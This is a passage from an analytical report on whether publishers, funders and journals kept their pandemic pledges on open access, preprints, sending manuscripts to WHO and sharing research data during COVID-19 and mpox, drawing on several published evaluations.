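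WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, and the US government's declaration expired the same month. The custom licences in PubMed Central then ran out, and the National Library of Medicine asked the publishers whether the articles could stay. Most of the articles remained, as the library announced in August in NLM Technical Bulletin's *Update on Access to Coronavirus-Related Articles in PubMed Central (PMC) COVID-19 Collection* (2023).

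The library's list has 57 entries, some of them for publishers and some for single journals or groups of journals. It shows three outcomes:

- 42 let their articles stay in the archive and remain available for bulk download and reuse. They include Elsevier, Springer Nature, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Science journals.
- 13 let people go on reading the articles in the archive but ended bulk reuse. They include Wiley, Sage, Taylor & Francis, Oxford University Press and Wolters Kluwer.
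- 2, the American Chemical Society and *The BMJ*, withdrew the articles that they had deposited under custom terms.

This is a much better result than Terry or Chiarelli and colleagues had feared, and it depended heavily on Elsevier and Springer Nature. The two companies had deposited around 200,000 articles between them by August 2022, so the collection would have shrunk badly if they had made the same choice as *The BMJ*. The custom terms did not oblige them to leave the articles in place, but it is not obvious what they would have gained by removing them, since by 2023 much of the early research on COVID-19 was out of date and few people would have paid to read it.

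The losses mainly affected text mining. Anyone can still read a Wiley paper in the archive, but researchers can no longer download it in bulk if it had only a custom licence. The library advised people who had built datasets from the collection to update them, because permission to reuse some articles had lapsed. Three of the five largest publishers withdrew this permission. The science advisers had asked for reuse as well as reading, and these publishers allowed it for about three years.

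*The BMJ*'s withdrawal broke no promise, since the journal had offered the articles only for the emergency, but it is surprising because its editors had long campaigned for openness in medical research. A paper withdrawn from the archive is not necessarily behind a paywall, because publishers may still offer it on their own websites, as NLM Technical Bulletin points out. A publisher might also charge for a paper on its own site while a free copy remains in PubMed Central. The library published lists of the articles it had removed from the archive, but it is much less clear how many papers publishers closed on their own sites.

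Depositing papers in PubMed Central may nonetheless have discouraged some publishers from withdrawing them. A publisher can put a paywall back on its own website without telling anyone, but to remove papers from the archive it had to ask a government library, which recorded the decision publicly and left a notice in place of each missing article.

### The same again for mpox

When WHO declared an emergency over monkeypox, now called mpox, in July 2022, publishers already had procedures in place from COVID-19. The science leaders' open letter went out on 4 August. Springer Nature opened its papers the same day, and within two weeks Elsevier, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Science* and several others had agreed to do so, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *The Scholarly Publishing Community and Research Organizations Respond to the Monkeypox Public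 Health Emergency* (2022).

The terms were also familiar. In the letter, which the White House published, the science leaders asked for broad reuse rights but for free access only "for at least the duration of this crisis". Springer Nature promised even less. Its *Mpox outbreak* (2022) said the company would assess the free access "on a rolling basis", which allowed it to end the access at any time.

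The National Library of Medicine applied what it had learned from the first round when it set up a second collection in PubMed Central, for mpox. This time it asked that every article have a machine-readable licence that clearly set out the terms of reuse, preferably a Creative Commons licence, according to the library's *PMC Mpox Collection*. It also accepted articles only from publishers that already deposited papers in PubMed Central. The new rules made each article's reuse terms clearer but excluded publishers that had no arrangement with the archive.

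cOAlition S thought the whole approach was wrong. Its director, Johan Rooryck, argued that funders should stop asking publishers for favours during each outbreak and simply require that all the research they pay for come out under an open licence. New papers would then be open before anyone knew that they would matter. This is the strongest remedy on offer, because it does not depend on publishers at all once the funder has set the rule. But Rooryck conceded that it would do nothing for papers already published. That is a serious gap in an outbreak of a known disease. The science leaders themselves noted that researchers had studied the monkeypox virus well, so much of what a doctor needed in 2022 was in older papers, many of them under publishers' control. For these, somebody would still have to ask.

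When WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, Elsevier responded as it had two years earlier. *Elsevier provides free access to research and clinical resources via Mpox Information Center* (2024) announced that the company had "relaunched" its mpox portal and that more than 1,700 articles and book chapters were now free. The wording suggests that at least some of them had not been free in between. Elsevier said it would keep the material open for as long as the emergency lasted. It also allowed public repositories to copy the research on the portal and let researchers reuse it without restriction, but these permissions last only while the portal "remains active" (Elsevier, *Mpox Information Center*, 2024), and Elsevier can decide when to close it.

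## Early release of findings through preprints and the WHO

Removing paywalls helps readers only after a paper is published, and a journal may take months to accept one. To avoid this delay, the signatories of the Joint Statement had promised that authors would post preprints and journals would send newly submitted manuscripts to WHO. Neither measure worked as well as removing paywalls. Waltman and colleagues found a preprint for only 5% of peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers, and WHO received so many manuscripts that it asked one publisher to stop sending them.

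### One reason fewer to wait

Suppose a doctor in February 2020 worked out which of her patients were likely to become seriously ill. She could help other hospitals within days by posting a preprint. But if her preferred journal still applied something like the Ingelfinger rule, she might lose the publication and much of the credit for her work. In the prior-release assurance, the signatory journals promised not to reject a paper because its findings had already been shared in this way.

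Journals could mostly keep this promise without changing their policies. When Chiarelli and colleagues asked publishers and funders what they had changed after signing, most cited policies they already had, such as assuring authors that they could post preprints. So the promise mainly reassured authors who still feared the old rule.

It didn't address the doctor's other worries, that a rival might read her preprint and publish a fuller study first, or that she had made a mistake a reviewer would have caught. A few journals addressed the first worry. eLife already had a "scoop protection" policy, under which editors don't reject a paper because competitors have just published similar results. In March 2020 it extended the policy to competing preprints, according to Research Information's *eLife changes peer review policy in wake of Covid-19*.

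WHO's own journal, the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, undertook to post every COVID-19 manuscript online within 24 hours of submission, while it was still under review. Authors would not have to post it themselves, and they would have a dated public record of their findings. Moorthy and colleagues explain that each manuscript would get a permanent identifier and a licence that required users to credit the authors. Authors whom the *Bulletin* rejected could go to another journal, and if no suitable journal accepted the paper, WHO would publish it as a working paper.

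F1000, another signatory, did not need the assurance because it publishes articles before organising their peer review. Its platforms published 364 COVID-19 articles between January 2020 and April 2021, and about half had passed review by the time Waltman and colleagues counted them. For those that passed, review typically took two to three months, during which anyone could read the article.

### Asking, offering and requiring

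Most journals still had to persuade authors to post preprints. Hindawi emailed authors whose papers were relevant, "strongly" encouraging them to post at once. PLOS and the Royal Society also encouraged authors to post, and PLOS would post manuscripts to bioRxiv for those who opted in. Springer Nature told authors that it expected them to share preprints immediately, and offered to post them on the Research Square server through a service called In Review while the journal reviewed the paper. It also encouraged authors whose papers it had rejected without review to share their findings. But Springer Nature acknowledged to Waltman and colleagues that it had struggled to monitor what authors did across so many journals.

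eLife went furthest. In March 2020 it made preprints the default for all submissions, on any subject, so that authors who did not want one had to opt out. By that December nearly 70% of the papers under review at eLife were already on a preprint server. The journal's editors suspected that many of the remaining authors had held off out of "inertia rather than opposition", as they wrote in eLife's *Peer Review*. They gave authors six more months in which to opt out, with an explanation, and planned to allow only rare exceptions after that. Since July 2021 eLife has reviewed only papers that are available as preprints.

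This rule seems to contradict the evaluation by Chiarelli and colleagues, which found no case of a signatory making preprints compulsory. eLife had signed the Joint Statement, and its rule was in force for almost two years before WHO ended the emergency. Wellcome is a second exception. Its *Open access policy 2021*, which covered papers submitted from 1 January of that year, required Wellcome-funded researchers to post a preprint under an open licence whenever rapid sharing would significantly benefit public health, "such as a disease outbreak". If they did not comply, Wellcome could refuse new grant applications or, in extreme cases, suspend an organisation's funding. Oddly, although Wellcome was one of the funders that commissioned the evaluation, the evaluation missed this policy.

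Chiarelli and colleagues mainly asked what organisations had changed because they signed, and they may well be right on that narrower point. eLife was changing its whole approach to publishing. Wellcome had announced its rule in November 2018 (infoDOCKET, *Wellcome Trust Releases Updated Open Access Policy*, 2018), more than a year before COVID-19 was identified.

Wellcome's rule was a much better advance commitment than the Joint Statement because it applied to identifiable people, required something specific of them, and carried penalties. In Times Higher Education's *Wellcome mandates publication before peer review in health crises*, Robert Kiley of Wellcome said the funder had deliberately avoided tying the rule to a WHO declaration "because that was too limiting". He objected that WHO acts only once a disease has spread to several countries, which is similar to GloPID-R's complaint that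 funders' rules took effect too late. Wellcome's rule itself came too late to cover papers submitted in 2020, when doctors knew least about COVID-19 and early findings were most useful.

Few others followed. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Commitments to early sharing of research and data during the pandemic*, no group felt able to take full responsibility for preprints, for example by requiring them. Journals had some excuse, because one that insists on a preprint may lose authors to one that doesn't. Funders did too, because they often learn about a paper only after it has been published. eLife took a smaller risk than most journals would have, because most of its authors were already posting preprints. The Joint Statement's loose wording also made it easy for each group to leave the job to others.

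### How many papers had a preprint

Waltman and colleagues concluded that the signatories had not kept their promise on preprints. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues found higher figures for papers linked to a signatory.

| | Waltman and colleagues | Vignola-Gagné and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to April 2021 | January 2020 to October 2021 |
| Database of papers | Dimensions | Scopus |
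| Papers counted | About 150,000 | About 60,000, after excluding about 100,000 |
| Preprint servers | A large number | arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and SSRN |
| Share with a preprint | 5% of all papers | 12% in signatory journals; 19% with a signatory funder; 5% with no signatory involved |

The biggest difference between the two counts is which papers they included. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues left out every paper they could not classify as linked or not linked to a signatory, usually because it lacked funding information. Among the papers they kept, the share with a preprint works out at roughly 11%. If hardly any of the excluded papers had a preprint, the share across all papers would fall to about 4% or 5%, and the two counts would nearly agree. This is plausible, because papers with a signatory funder had one of the highest shares, and papers with no recorded funder may well have had the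 lowest.

The databases also differ in coverage. Dimensions includes almost anything with a registered identifier. Colavizza (2021), in *Meta-research on COVID-19*, cites a comparison from early in the pandemic that found Dimensions and Google Scholar had the best coverage of COVID-19 research outside biomedicine. A broader database probably includes more papers from fields where few people post preprints, which lowers the share.

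Matching preprints to published papers is difficult because authors change titles and often do not tell the server that a journal has published their work, so the servers' own records miss many matches. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues found some of the missing ones with software that looked for similar titles, first authors and years. When they checked the results against matches that authors had reported, 94% were correct. But they searched only four servers and left out Research Square, where Springer Nature was offering to post its authors' manuscripts. Waltman and colleagues thought that the true share was probably a little above the 5% they reported.

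None of these corrections would bring the share close to the roughly 90% of papers that were free to read. Publisher size made little difference here. Signatory journals outside the five largest publishers also had preprints for only 12% of their COVID-19 papers, although many of these journals had long supported open research. Any publisher needs the author's cooperation to release a manuscript early.

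The higher share among papers with signatory funders doesn't by itself show that signing made a difference, although Vignola-Gagné and colleagues estimate that the Joint Statement probably had some effect. Wellcome and eLife were promoting preprints before 2020, and researchers with grants from large medical funders may have been more likely to post them anyway.

The low shares also understate how much research came out early. Researchers posted about 40,000 COVID-19 preprints by April 2021, several times the number that Waltman and colleagues could match to a paper. Months later, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues could find a published version for 47% of the COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv, 39% on medRxiv and only 18% on SSRN. Some of the rest were probably still under review, and others may never have been good enough to publish. Preprints gave readers tens of thousands of findings that they would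 otherwise have received later or not at all. One interviewee told Chiarelli and colleagues that government advisers regularly went through preprints for evidence.

### Copies for WHO

Several publishers at first kept their promise to send manuscripts to WHO. PLOS sent all its COVID-19 articles and emailed the authors to notify them and to encourage those without a preprint to post one. eLife told authors in its standard post-submission email that it shared relevant manuscripts with WHO, and its staff initially sent them manually. Hindawi also wrote to its authors before sharing their work.

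Springer Nature gave authors 24 hours to raise any concerns, which the Joint Statement did not require. However, the publisher says it sent articles that its journals had "received and peer reviewed". This suggests that it left out papers that editors rejected without review, although the promise covered findings from the moment of submission.

WHO could not cope with the volume of manuscripts. Hindawi recalls sending articles until WHO said it was "inundated" and asked the publisher to stop. Springer Nature and WHO agreed to end transfers on 26 November 2020, about two and a half years before WHO declared the emergency over. The publishers can hardly be blamed for stopping when WHO no longer wanted the manuscripts. The drafters had set no limit on what journals should send and had not planned for WHO being unable to read it all.

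This oversight was understandable in January 2020, because an outbreak the size of Zika would have produced a manageable number of papers. *Open science saves lives* (Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had released more than 80,000 papers and preprints on COVID-19 by mid-October. Journals also receive many more manuscripts than they publish, and WHO could receive the same study three times if its author tried three journals in turn.

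Someone had to choose which research was worth reading, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave this job to its own staff. In a typical week they picked between 11 and 19 papers and preprints and published short summaries of them, a practice that continued until December 2021. Journal editors, who were already reading the manuscripts, could have done something similar for WHO by forwarding only findings that might change its advice, though they would sometimes have misjudged which ones mattered.

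It is also unclear how much WHO gained from a private copy. If an author had posted a preprint, WHO's staff and everyone else could find it. The transfers were most useful when authors refused to post one. WHO could get urgent findings faster through direct contact with the people who held them. A public health agency told Chiarelli and colleagues that South Africa had shared all its findings on the Omicron variant with WHO in a detailed conversation, well before any publication.

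### Flawed findings, in preprints and in journals

Critics of preprints usually object that some are wrong and that, in a pandemic, people may act on them before anyone notices. Besançon and colleagues, who strongly favour open research, complain that news agencies reported unreliable results from unreviewed preprints. They also point to much duplicated work. By 26 April 2020, researchers had registered 218 trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. Preprints came too late to prevent this kind of waste, because other teams learn from them what a study found rather than what it plans to do.

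The servers responded by screening more strictly. bioRxiv and medRxiv had always checked that manuscripts were complete and free of plagiarism, and had expert volunteers look for unscientific claims and biosecurity threats. For COVID-19 they also checked for results that might cause harm, and in particular rejected studies that predicted treatments from computer modelling alone. This was sensible, but both servers had signed the Joint Statement and were now turning away some of the early findings they had promised to support releasing. Screening is also much quicker and less thorough than peer review, so it could stop obvious dangers but not subtle errors.

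Readers' comments were supposed to catch some of the errors in preprints. Waltman and colleagues surveyed researchers who had posted COVID-19 preprints in mid-2021, and 53% of those who replied had received feedback. Almost a quarter of the feedback was detailed, according to Rzayeva, Henriques and colleagues (2023), but much of it was sent privately. Respondents also said that journal review was more likely than preprint feedback to lead to major changes. Only 6% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, so the exact figures may be off. But if the pattern is right, it supports the critics, because a preprint may change substantially before it becomes a paper and its early readers can't know which parts will change.

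In March 2020, a group of publishers and other organisations, including PLOS, set up the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative to speed up peer review (PLOS, *Study finds COVID-19 research freely accessible*, 2021). They launched it publicly in April, and it grew to 22 members. The initiative recruited more than 2,000 researchers from 110 countries who were willing to review at short notice. Its members also agreed a process for passing a rejected paper to another publisher along with its reviews. The initiative supported two projects for reviewing preprints in public. One was a platform called Outbreak Science PREreview, and the other was *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, an MIT Press journal that published reviews of selected preprints.

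On average, journals published COVID-19 papers substantially faster than similar papers on other subjects, but it is hard to tell how much the initiative contributed because journals also had their own fast-track arrangements. Waltman and colleagues judged that public review of preprints remained "small-scale and experimental", a criticism made more credible by their own association with the initiative.

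Faster review had its own risks. Besançon and colleagues looked at 29 COVID-19 papers and preprints that had been retracted or had received a formal expression of concern. In eight cases the reason was the study's design or analysis, and only three of those eight were preprints. Of the other five papers, one had passed peer review in less than three days, and another involved an editor with a conflict of interest. Eight cases are far too few to compare error rates, and a bad preprint may stay on a server without anyone formally retracting it. Still, these cases show that publication in a journal did not guarantee quality.

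The best-known failure involved two leading medical journals, both signatories. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had the records of tens of thousands of hospital patients. WHO paused its trial of the drug within days. Outside researchers found figures that made little sense, and Surgisphere refused to let independent reviewers examine the full data. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in early June, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on the company's data the same day.

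Both Surgisphere papers had been through peer review, so they are a poor argument for making doctors wait for journal publication. Besançon and colleagues blame Surgisphere's failure to share its data. The reviewers had only the manuscript, and even a careful reviewer can miss invented or faulty records without seeing them. Under the Joint Statement, the data should have been available "as rapidly and widely as possible", but neither journal had made this a condition of publication.

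### When the state must approve the paper

All these arrangements depended on authors being free to release their findings, but researchers in China did not have that freedom under the approval rules that the Associated Press uncovered.

For a researcher who needed government approval to publish, the assurance about prior release was of little use, because the obstacle was the government, not the journal. A preprint is normally quick because the author alone decides when to post it, and an approval requirement removes that advantage. Journals could not help by forwarding manuscripts to WHO either, because they would not receive a manuscript until officials had cleared it.

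The controls did not stop Chinese research from coming out. Studies that Colavizza reviewed found that the earliest papers on the disease, up to March 2020, came mainly from China and other Asian countries. But readers abroad could not tell which findings officials had held back. This matters more than the number of papers, because if officials were more likely to approve reassuring or flattering results, the published research would mislead people even if every paper was sound.

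Findings that officials suppressed do not appear in the compliance figures, because both counts start from papers that a journal published. A country could therefore block its most important results and still have a high share of preprints among the papers it let through.

When government agencies signed, Wellcome could have asked them to disclose whose approval they needed to share, or asked the ministry that gave this approval to sign too. It could also have asked agencies to announce any order that stopped them from sharing. An agency under a secret order might have been unable to announce it, but it could have agreed to confirm every month that it was still free to publish. Other signatories could then have treated a missing confirmation as a warning to stop relying on its promise.

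## How much research data was shared

The signatories of the Joint Statement had also promised that researchers would share their data, but most researchers did not. Nearly nine in ten COVID-19 papers were free to read, but only about 3% to 6% included the name of a public repository that held their data. The main exception was the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists had begun to share before the Joint Statement existed.

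Published figures on data sharing range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Suppose a hospital team has finished testing a drug on 300 COVID-19 patients. In their paper, they can include a data availability statement, a passage on whether and how readers can obtain the data. They can promise to send the data to anyone who asks. They can make a data deposit by placing an anonymised record of each patient in a repository. Even then, other researchers may be unable to use the data because the link is dead, an embargo is in force or a committee has to approve each request. Each step requires the team to do more work and give up more control, and far fewer teams take the later steps than the earlier ones.

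A paper can also report many figures without sharing the underlying data. In *COVID-19: Where is the data?*, Larrègue, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) point out that the retracted Surgisphere articles included detailed tables but not the patient records behind them.

### What authors wrote in their papers

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues made the largest count. They used software to search COVID-19 papers for the usual headings of a data availability statement, and then to search the text beneath for the names of known repositories. They found a statement in 42% to 45% of the papers, with hardly any difference between papers linked to a signatory and the rest.

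These shares are too low, because the software found only 62% of the statements in a sample that the team checked by hand. The true share may be nearer 70%. The software can't have missed statements at the same rate in all journals. In signatory journals outside the five largest publishers, it found a statement in 76% of papers, and if it had missed 38% of the statements there too, more than 100% of those papers would have had one. Most of the missed statements were probably in other journals.

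Chiarelli and colleagues report that, among papers with a statement, authors named a repository in slightly less than 5% of those with no signatory involved and in 22% to 24% of those linked to a signatory. These percentages leave out every paper that had no statement, so they don't mean that almost a quarter of signatories' papers came with data.

The annex gives lower figures, such as 10.6% for papers with a signatory funder. Its wording is inconsistent about whether these are shares of all papers or only of papers with a statement, but they must be shares of all the papers whose full text the software could search. Of the papers with a signatory funder, 43.8% had a statement. If 10.6% of all these papers named a repository, the share among those with a statement is 10.6 divided by 43.8, or 24%, as in the main report. The same calculation for papers without a signatory, 2.0 divided by 43.5,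 gives just under 5%.

| Link to the Joint Statement | Had a statement | Named a repository in it | Named a repository, as a share of papers with a statement | Named a repository, in a hand check of 50 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signatory involved | 43.5% | 2.0% | 5% | 6% |
| Signatory journal | 44.8% | 6.1% | 14% | 8% |
| Signatory journal outside the five largest publishers | 76.2% | 7.3% | 10% | Not checked |
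| Signatory research organisation | 41.9% | 9.3% | 22% | 20% |
| Signatory funder | 43.8% | 10.6% | 24% | 30% |

Source: Vignola-Gagné and colleagues; the fourth column is calculated from the second and third

The 22% to 24% figure therefore applies only to papers linked to a signatory through a funder or research organisation. For papers in signatory journals, which made up the great majority of the signatories' papers, the figure is about 14%.

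Authors in smaller publishers' journals were far more likely than others to write a data availability statement, but barely more likely to name a repository. Statements are therefore a poor measure of sharing. A journal can get one from nearly every author by adding a compulsory box to its submission form, but getting the data is much harder.

Vignola-Gagné and colleagues advise against using their figures to estimate how common data deposits were, but they consider it a robust finding that deposits were more common for papers with a signatory funder or journal. The evidence is convincing for funders, since the hand check found a repository in 15 of 50 papers, against 3 of 50 with no signatory involved. It is much weaker for journals, where the hand check found a repository in 4 of 50 papers (8%), only one more than in the comparison group. The software could also search the full text of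 only 29% of the papers without a signatory, against about half of the others, and nobody knows which group this favours.

Most COVID-19 papers, about 93,000, had no funding information and so belong to none of the groups in the table. Of these, 2.2% named a repository. Combining them with the groups in the table, weighted by size, gives an estimate of about 3.5% for all COVID-19 papers. If the statements that the software missed were just as likely to name a repository, the share would be between 5% and 6%. Signatories had already reached about that level after their previous pledge, as 6% of Zika papers linked to a signatory named a repository in 2017, and between 5% and 10% did in the following years.

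More than nine in ten papers named no repository. Some could not be expected to name one, because the count includes review articles, which usually produce no new data, and studies based entirely on data that were already public. But neither group is likely to be nearly large enough to explain the figure.

### Preprints and "reasonable" requests

The signatories had promised clear data availability statements in preprints too. medRxiv, the main server for medical preprints, requires a statement from every author. bioRxiv does not, and Vignola-Gagné and colleagues found statements in only 28% of its COVID-19 preprints. Yet authors named a repository in almost the same share of preprints on both servers, 3.2% on medRxiv and 2.8% on bioRxiv. On SSRN, which hosts a lot of social science, the share was 0.8%.

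These shares are even lower than those for journal papers, perhaps because the authors had not yet had time to tidy their data. Some wrote that the data would soon be in a repository. Two of the Joint Statement's promises conflict here, because a researcher who posts a preprint as early as possible will often do so before the data are ready for others to use.

What medRxiv's authors wrote in their compulsory statements is clear from the study by Larrègue and colleagues. They took 7,394 COVID-19 preprints posted between January and early November 2020, along with 5,350 medRxiv preprints on other subjects, and used keywords to classify as many of the statements as they could. Among the COVID-19 preprints:

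- 11.2% declared that the data were available
- 11.8% gave a link
- 18.2% used data that were already public
- 42.8% offered the data on request, compared with 52% of the preprints on other subjects

The 11.2% is much higher than the 3.2% in the other study, but Vignola-Gagné and colleagues counted authors only if they named a repository on the team's list. An author who declares data available may not have put the data where readers can find them.

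Offers to share data on request became more common among COVID-19 preprints as the year went on. In 8% of the preprints, authors said they would agree only to a "reasonable" request, and Larrègue and colleagues questioned what would count as unreasonable. The author decides, and may be competing with the person asking. Such an offer gives readers the impression that the data are open, even though the author remains as free to refuse as before.

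Someone has to check who is requesting patient records and why. A repository can also do this, with published rules and staff whose careers do not depend on the decision.

### What trial researchers planned and promised

Sharing data from clinical trials might have helped patients most. A small trial may be inconclusive, but researchers who have the anonymised record of every participant, known as individual patient data, can pool several trials and look for effects that no single trial could detect.

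When researchers register a trial, they are supposed to state whether they will share individual patient data. In *Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency*, Merson, Ndwandwe and colleagues examined the records that 18 registries had sent to a WHO database by December 2020. Of 6,108 COVID-19 trials, 13.7% planned to share these data, compared with 11.7% of trials on non-priority diseases registered in the same year. About 44% of the COVID-19 records had no information on sharing, partly because some registries had passed hardly any of it on to WHO. Among trials that did state a plan, the gap was smaller, with about 25% of those on COVID-19 and 24% of the others intending to share.

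An earlier survey was slightly more encouraging. *COVID-19 trials* (Li, von Isenburg and colleagues, 2021) examined 924 trials from the first half of 2020 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry. Researchers intended to share data from 15.7% of the trials and did not intend to for 47.6%. For the rest, they were undecided or did not say. Li and colleagues called this a notable increase on previous surveys, which had found between 5.5% and 10.8% willing to share. But willingness to share was rising anyway. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that studies registered after 2018 were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to have a plan to share data. The comparison with other trials from 2020 is therefore the better test of whether the pandemic mattered, and it shows almost no difference.

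Researchers promised to share data immediately on publication for only 56 of the 924 trials (6%). Li and colleagues thought a wait of up to a year might be quick in normal times but was alarming when cases were doubling within days or weeks.

Across all diseases in 2019 and 2020, half of the registered trials that recruited in Sub-Saharan Africa planned to share individual patient data, compared with 9% of trials that recruited only in rich countries. The African figure is higher than one might expect, given the fear in poorer countries of becoming "data exporters". Merson and colleagues don't know why it is so high, but suggest that funders' rules or the regional registry's policies may explain it. In South Asia the figure was under 3%, but the Indian registry had sent WHO no information on sharing. Commercially backed trials were about as likely as others to plan to share (11.5% against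 11.2%).

Many more researchers offered to share their data when they published their results than when they registered their trials. In May 2020 Li and colleagues found only 28 publications on COVID-19 trials, some of which only described a trial's design, and 6 of the 28 included an offer to share data. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers a later, larger set of about 250 trials, and the published reports of 155 included such an offer. In 58 cases the report contradicted the trial's registry entry on data sharing, and in 54 of those the answer had changed from "no" or "undecided" to "yes".

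Some of these researchers may have come to see the value of sharing. Another possible explanation is that saying "yes" had come to require little of them. Since July 2018, journals that belong to the ICMJE have required a data sharing statement with every trial report, but they do not require anyone to share data. An author reluctant to say "no" to a leading journal can offer to answer emails, as 106 of the 155 did. Only 32 said they would use an online repository.

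The signatories of the Joint Statement had also promised to share "interim" data, meaning data from research still under way. Only two of the trial reports described a plan to share data during the trial. The signatories made no exception for trials, although researchers have good reason to be cautious, since early results can influence how doctors and patients behave in the rest of the trial.

### From a promise to the data

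For *Open Science and COVID-19 Randomized Controlled Trials*, Borghi, Payne and colleagues (2022) read 539 papers published before the end of 2021 on trials of drugs and other treatments for COVID-19. Signatories of the Joint Statement had published 83% of them, so the study is a fair test of how the pledge worked in practice for some of the most important research of the pandemic.

The authors of 331 papers had included a data availability statement, and 303 of them indicated that readers could get the data somehow:

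- 196 told readers to ask the authors
- 55 told readers to ask someone else, such as the trial's sponsor
- 25 said the data were in the paper or its supplementary files
- 19 named a data repository
- 8 named a trial registry or some other route

Of the 19 that named a repository, only 7 gave a link that led to a page where readers could get the data. Although 92% of the statements offered data, only 1.3% of the papers had a working link to a repository. The second figure is a much better guide to what a researcher could have used that day. It may be a little low, because a determined reader might have found some of the other deposits, and Borghi and colleagues did not email anyone to check whether they would share data as promised.

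The best evidence on promised deposits comes mostly from before the pandemic. *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors...* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) studied 487 trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between July 2018 and April 2020. All three journals had signed up to the Zika Statement and did so again for COVID-19. In 334 papers, the researchers declared that they would share data. The team found two sets of individual patient data that anyone could download, both from the same trial.

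Another 89 papers promised data through a repository, and the team found the data for 17 of them. The other 72 promises had not necessarily been broken, since many of the datasets were under embargo or awaiting regulators' approval of the drug, and some were probably deposited later. Almost half of all the papers that promised data imposed an embargo, and about half of those embargoes lasted more than a year or had no stated end. Such delays may be tolerable for a trial of a blood-pressure drug, but in a pandemic, data released after a year can be too late to change anyone's treatment.

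Researchers were least likely to promise data for trials funded only by companies (61%) and most likely for those funded by the US National Institutes of Health (89%). In the registries, by contrast, commercial backing made no difference. When researchers had promised data through a repository, the funder had no clear effect on whether the data were there, though the numbers are small.

*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* tested whether data could be obtained on request from 130 trials, half from before ICMJE's rule on data-sharing statements and half from after. Five trials had promised data on request, but requests that followed the instructions in their statements received no reply. Data were also requested from the 119 trials that had no statement. Investigators from 19 of these replied; 11 declined, and four agreed but never sent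 anything.

The team ended up with data for 4 of the 130 trials, two from before the rule and two from after it. These were surgical trials, not research done in response to a pandemic, and five promises are too few to estimate how often COVID-19 researchers kept theirs. But the result shows that journals can make statements compulsory without making any more data available, and it gives little reason to count "available on request" as sharing.

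Vivli, a platform through which researchers can apply for trial data, received more than 200 requests in 2020. By December, nobody had published anything based on its COVID-19 data, according to *Clinical Trial Data Sharing for COVID-19–Related Research*. One reason was that many trials had only just finished. The paper also cites practical obstacles, including the access agreements that data providers ask for and a shortage of skilled analysts.

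### The first genome

The record for sharing virus sequences is very different. Scientists released the first complete genome of the new coronavirus around 10 or 11 January 2020, almost three weeks before Wellcome published the Joint Statement. According to Borghi and colleagues, it appeared on Virological, an online discussion forum, and then in GenBank. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, identifying and sequencing the virus took almost three months.

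The release was probably the most useful act of data sharing in the pandemic. It let laboratories elsewhere start designing tests and vaccines without waiting for a sample from China. "We didn't need the virus, we just needed the sequence," an academic told Chiarelli and colleagues. Another interviewee praised the Joint Statement as a reminder to share and called the original sequence "a good case in point". The release does show why sharing matters, but it came before the Joint Statement, so the statement cannot have caused it.

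Sharing was easier for geneticists. Most funders of genomic research already required grant holders to deposit their data publicly, as Merson and colleagues note, so depositing a sequence was routine long before 2020. A viral sequence is also a string of letters in a standard format that another laboratory can use straight away, whereas hospital trial records may need weeks of cleaning and explanation. The sequence describes the virus rather than the patient, which removes much of the worry about privacy.

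### GISAID's bargain

The remaining obstacle to sharing was credit for the data. GISAID, the influenza data initiative, had run a database since 2008 under terms designed to prevent disputes like the later one over the Brazilian Zika genomes. From January 2020, it became the most popular primary source of coronavirus genomes.

GISAID's data are free, but users must confirm who they are and sign an agreement before downloading them. Registered users can see each submission as soon as GISAID's curators have checked it. They must acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the sequences, and they may not republish the data without the supplier's permission. Suppliers keep their rights in what they deposit. Many researchers welcomed these terms as fairer to laboratories in poorer countries, which could contribute without giving up control of their data.

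GISAID's terms also drew complaints. GenBank and its partner databases in Europe and Japan impose no such restrictions, so anyone can copy, combine and repost their data. Chiarelli and colleagues explain that a researcher who merges GISAID sequences with data from elsewhere may be unable to share the combined dataset. A journal may ask for the data behind a paper even though GISAID's agreement forbids posting them. Other scientists who want to check the result have to register with GISAID and rebuild the dataset from the original entries.

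The value of GISAID's restrictions depends on what contributors would have done without them. If most would have used GenBank anyway, the restrictions made a lot of research harder for little benefit. But the history of Zika and bird flu suggests that at least some laboratories would have held their sequences back until they had published. In an outbreak, a sequence that every registered scientist can use immediately is more useful than one that everybody can use a year later. GISAID's terms also gave researchers some protection against rivals, which the Joint Statement did not.

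To learn whether a mutation made people sicker or weakened a vaccine, scientists needed to link the genomes to records of patients' outcomes, which researchers shared less than any other data. In 2020 Health Data Research UK, a British research institute, identified nearly 100 separate repositories of good COVID-19 data. It convened an international alliance, ICODA, to help researchers find and combine the data, though they needed accreditation to use ICODA's shared workspace.

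## Whether the statement changed what signatories did

To measure a pledge's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same organisations would have done without signing it. Compliance rates alone don't show whether the Joint Statement had any effect. Nine in ten COVID-19 papers were free to read, so the signatories came close to keeping their promise on access, but publishers might have opened their papers in a pandemic anyway. Few authors posted preprints, but even fewer might have done so without the Joint Statement.

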